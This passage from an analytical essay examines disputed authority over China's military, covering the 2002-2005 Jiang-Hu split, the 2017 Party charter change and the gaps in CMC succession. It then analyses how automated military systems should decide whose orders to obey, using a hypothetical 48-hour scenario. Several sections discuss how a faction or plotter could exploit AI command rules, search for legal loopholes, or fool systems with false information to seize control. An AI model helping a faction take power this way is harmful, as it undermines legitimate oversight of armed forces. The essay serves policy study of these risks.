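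The evidence here is a little stronger, but most of it is indirect, such as the PLA's requests for surveillance tools and Zhang Shengmin's call for investigators to share information. So far, the purges have probably raised *q* more than AI has. Most of the army still consists of people, whom a faction would have to persuade or deceive.

A published case of tampering would be the most useful evidence, but the leadership has a strong reason to conceal any case it finds. If it announced that an engineer had altered what Xi saw, other engineers would learn that this was possible.

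## Whose orders a system obeys when authority is disputed

The instruction "obey the chairman" is clear on an ordinary day, but not if the chairman disappears or two people have a claim to his authority. The argument that AI protects the chairman depends on that instruction being clear. When it isn't, the outcome depends on whether engineers built the army's systems to obey a person, an office or an institution, and in China these have not always meant obeying the same man. A faction needs the fewest people if the systems already accept its leader's orders as valid.

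### Two leaders, 2002 to 2005

Hu Jintao became general secretary in November 2002, but Jiang Zemin remained CMC chairman even though he had left the Central Committee. As Snape points out, Jiang could still represent the Party's will to the army while someone else led the Party. As a vice chairman of the commission, Hu was Jiang's subordinate there.

Some officers seem to have disliked this arrangement. In March 2003 the army's newspaper quoted two military delegates to the legislature, who said that one center means loyalty and two centers mean problems. Mulvenon explains the wordplay in *Reduced Budgets, the “Two Centers,” and Other Mysteries*. The Chinese character for loyalty puts one "center" above a "heart", and a character for trouble puts two. The delegates named nobody, but Mulvenon took the article as an attack on Jiang and thought the arrangement badly suited to a crisis.

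During the SARS epidemic that spring, the army's logistics chief told troops to carry out the instructions of both Hu and Jiang, while Guo Boxiong named only Jiang. Then an accident killed all 70 people aboard a submarine. Jiang's condolences were dated 2 May, Hu's came a day later, and only Hu called for an investigation. In *The Crucible of Tragedy*, Mulvenon saw "an unclear chain of command".

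That may be too strong. Jiang was legally the chairman, and Mulvenon describes no unit that received conflicting orders from Jiang and Hu. RSIS (2002), a Singapore research school, argued in a commentary that Jiang had stayed to help Hu gain experience with the army, not to use it in a power struggle. The evidence suggests officers were unsure whose wishes mattered more, but not that they doubted whose orders were valid.

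The handover was less orderly. In mid-2004 the leadership argued over whether Jiang should go, and Kou writes that Guo and Xu Caihou took Jiang's side. Jiang gave up the chairmanship of the Party commission that September. Mulvenon writes in *The King Is Dead! Long Live the King!* that Jiang now called it "necessary" for one person to lead the Party, the state and the army. Yet he remained chairman of the state commission for another six months. Miller writes in *National People’s Congress Completes Jiang-Hu Succession* that China normally avoids conflict between the two commissions by giving them the same chairman and members. The legislature accepted Jiang's resignation on 8 March 2005 and elected Hu on 13 March, so the state commission apparently had no chairman for five days.

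From September 2004 to March 2005, Hu Jintao chaired the Party's Central Military Commission while Jiang Zemin still chaired the state commission. This caused no known trouble, because everyone understood that the Party chairman held the real authority. The constitution, however, gives leadership of the armed forces to the state commission. That winter, a system would have obeyed Jiang if it had been programmed from the constitution, but Hu if it had been programmed from Party practice.

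### What the 2017 charter change closed

The same gap can open whenever a Party congress chooses a new chairman, because the old one may keep the state title until the legislature meets months later. Before 2017 the state constitution put the chairman in charge of the commission's work, but the Party charter had no such provision. Snape asks what would have happened if the two chairmen had disagreed in a crisis, and whether support might have gathered around the state chairman, who had the clearer legal claim.

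The 2017 revision of the Party charter removed that advantage. According to the summary in China Daily's *中国共产党百科∣党的中央军事委员会 the Central Military Commission of the Party* (2021), the charter provides that the Party commission's chairman "assumes overall responsibility" for its work. A new Party chairman therefore has full authority from the first day.

The revision did not require the two chairmanships to change hands together, so two people could still hold them for several months, each with a document that put him in charge. Chinese officers would know that the Party comes first, but engineers would have to write that into the software. Snape thinks the commission's Work Rules probably gained a line in 2017 calling it the highest military body of both Party and state. That line would help, but it treats the two commissions as one, so it would not settle a dispute between two chairmen.

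A split is less likely now that Xi has discredited dividing the posts. It is also unlikely at the next congress, because Xi is widely expected to win a fourth term as Party leader, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

### Who acts when the chairman cannot

No public rule names who would take command of China's armed forces if the CMC chairmanship became vacant. The constitution does provide for succession to the presidency, a largely ceremonial post that Xi also holds. In China Daily's English text, the president may entrust some powers to the vice president, who takes over if the presidency becomes vacant. If both posts are empty, the head of the legislature's standing committee acts as president. The two articles on the CMC contain no similar provision and do not state what its vice chairmen do.

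Filling a vacancy in the state commission's chairmanship would take a session of the full legislature, which normally meets once a year. Its standing committee or a fifth of the deputies can call an extra session. The standing committee can appoint other members of the commission between sessions, but only if the chairman nominates them, so it could not appoint anyone while the chairmanship was vacant. The Party's Central Committee, which chooses the Party commission, would presumably act first.

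A temporary absence is harder to handle because there is no vacancy to fill. Under the Work Rules, a vice chairman can run a meeting only with the chairman's approval. If nobody can reach the chairman, the commission may be unable to meet under the rules even to discuss his absence. The full rules are secret and may cover this case, and a nuclear-armed state probably has some private arrangement for it.

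Earlier leaders partly solved this problem by making the intended successor a civilian vice chairman, as Hu was under Jiang. Xi has not done so. In a Taiwanese military journal, Chen Jinping and Wu Yufang (2023) argue that because commission members have no fixed terms and no rule provides for a civilian vice chairman, everything depends on Xi's will, which could lead to power struggles and instability. These gaps predate Xi's rule. Lai Shishang, a Taiwanese army colonel, wrote after the 2012 congress that no specific legal rules governed the commission's size or its members' qualifications and terms.

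The commission's size matters most when authority is disputed. In late 2004 it had 11 members, including the heads of the four general departments and three of the services. If the chairman had disappeared then, ten people with different careers and interests would have had to agree on, or at least argue about, what to do, whereas today only one general would be left.

### The specification problem

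If engineers train a military system to follow both the law and the leader, the leader's orders will be lawful in almost every training example. A system that had learned to follow the law and one that had learned to follow the leader would behave identically in those examples and pass the same tests. They would differ only when the law and the leader conflicted, which might first happen during a coup.

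Davidson and colleagues show why it is difficult to resolve conflicts between the leader and the law by ranking one above the other. If the leader comes first, the system will carry out illegal orders. If the law comes first, the system has to judge what is legal, and people may not trust it to overrule a commander who insists that an order is lawful. Legality is also a matter of degree, so someone must decide how much legal risk the system should accept. If it refuses whenever it has doubts, it will be much less useful in a war.

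A strict rule can also be easier to get around than a vague one. Davidson and colleagues suggest that people might train a system to follow the letter of the law because they do not trust it to interpret the spirit. A leader with good AI advisers could then search for a loophole that human officers would never take seriously. Militaries might also deploy systems that nobody had trained on coup attempts. A plotter who could test how those systems would react would then take far less risk than one who had to guess.

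In China the law and the leader seem less likely to conflict, since the law puts the chairman in charge. Davidson and colleagues raise a harder question about constitutional crises, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. Ranking the chairman above everyone else does not settle whose orders a system should obey if the system cannot identify who is acting for him.

### Forty-eight hours without the chairman

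In a hypothetical future, an automated brigade guards the leadership compound and the command center. The chairman's aircraft loses contact, and nobody can reach him for 48 hours. The commission's only vice chairman says the chairman had told him to take charge in an emergency, and orders the brigade to let his troops in. The director of the chairman's office, who holds the office's command codes, says the chairman left instructions with her, and orders the brigade to keep everyone out. Both may be sincere, but neither can prove what the chairman told them.

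| Rule built into the brigade | Who gains | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the named person | The chairman, if he returns free and well | Nobody can give a new order until he does |
| Obey whoever holds the office's credentials | The director | The brigade cannot tell delegation from theft |
| Require the commission's agreement | The vice chairman, or nobody, depending on how the rule counts members | One absence can paralyze a small commission or hand it to one man |
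| Halt | Whoever has the most human troops nearby | Anyone can disable the brigade by starting a dispute |

Under the first rule, the brigade checks for the chairman's own voice and fingerprints, so it ignores both officials and continues with its last order. That is harmless if the order was to guard a building, but if other automated forces were in the middle of an exercise near Taiwan, nobody could call them off. Both officials would also want to find the chairman first, since whoever held him could force him to speak or use recordings to imitate him. If he were dead, whoever could enter another name in the system might decide the succession. Even an orderly retirement requires entering a new name, since a system tied to Jiang by name would otherwise have kept obeying him after he resigned.

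Under the second rule, the director wins the dispute within minutes and the brigade keeps working. This is the best result if the chairman did leave instructions with her, but the worst if she took the codes without permission. Tying authority to an office also doesn't always make it clear who holds that authority. If only confirmed officers received codes, the acting officers who, according to CNA, seem to fill many senior PLA posts would have none.

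The safety of the commission rule, which sounds the safest, depends on how many members the commission has and which of them count toward a majority. If an order needs a majority of all members, four of the six people left in a commission of seven could approve it without the chairman, and neither official could act alone. A commission of two would need both votes, so no order would be valid without the chairman and the brigade would in effect halt. If the rule counts only members within reach, the vice chairman in a commission of two could approve orders by himself.

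Formal membership can also be misleading. Zhang Youxia kept his seat until late August 2026, so for most of this year the commission formally had four members: Xi, Zhang Shengmin, and the two generals under investigation. If Xi had been out of contact, a majority of three would have required both generals' votes.

Always requiring agreement would also contradict the chairman responsibility system, so the rule would have to apply only in the chairman's absence. A faction might then declare a healthy chairman absent.

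Halting the machines helps the vice chairman even though neither official gets to use them, because he has soldiers and the director does not. The rule also invites sabotage, since a plotter or a foreign intelligence service could trigger a halt just by making a rival claim look credible. And "halt" has to be defined for each kind of system, because a ground robot can stop where it is, but a drone has to land somewhere, and an air defense system that stops working leaves the capital exposed.

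A better design would combine the rules. Air defense could keep running while the system froze any order to move forces inside China, and a deputy whom the chairman had named in advance could take over if the chairman was out of contact for, say, 12 hours. This would settle the dispute between the two officials if the chairman were willing to name a deputy. He might refuse, because a deputy whom the whole army's software recognized would be a second center of power and would gain if the chairman was out of contact for longer than that.

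### How officers handle the same dispute

A human colonel guarding the compound would have more choices than these rules allow. He could call both officials, ask to see the chairman, find out what other units were doing, and keep the gates shut while he waited for an answer. He could ask for a written order, as Xu Qinxian said he would have preferred in 1989, or refuse outright. Officers can also avoid choosing between leaders. In 2003 the logistics chief cited both Hu and Jiang, which offended neither and left open which of them outranked the other.

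Waiting can be risky because it can give a faction time to win. Officers also have careers to protect, which a machine would not, and they may ask questions only to find out which side is stronger. Guo and Xu owed their rise to Jiang, and they backed him in 2004 when the leadership was divided.

Engineers could also build a system that asks for confirmation and waits. But Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to have less context than people and to be easier to fool, for example with false information about recent events. The colonel might know that the vice chairman and the chairman had quarreled last month, or recognize that a message did not sound like the chairman. If a single model ran the whole brigade, every unit would probably make the same mistake at once. A hundred officers would be unlikely to all make it, and the first few to object might make the others hesitate.

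### What is known about Chinese systems

No public source shows whether any Chinese military system accepts orders from a particular person, an office or an institution, or how it handles conflicting orders. The PLA's known systems mostly provide advice or leave the command to fire to a person, so for now it would mainly be officers who had to decide whose orders to follow if authority were disputed.

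Official language would not give an engineer a clear answer. The constitution puts an office in charge, the Party claims absolute leadership as an institution, and circulars tell the troops to follow Chairman Xi. An engineer who asked which of these should prevail if Xi were incapacitated would be asking who should succeed him, and few officials would feel safe answering. Engineers might then settle for whatever was easiest to build, probably a check of credentials, which most computer networks already use to authorize commands. Under that rule, the director of the chairman's office would control the brigade while the aircraft was still missing.
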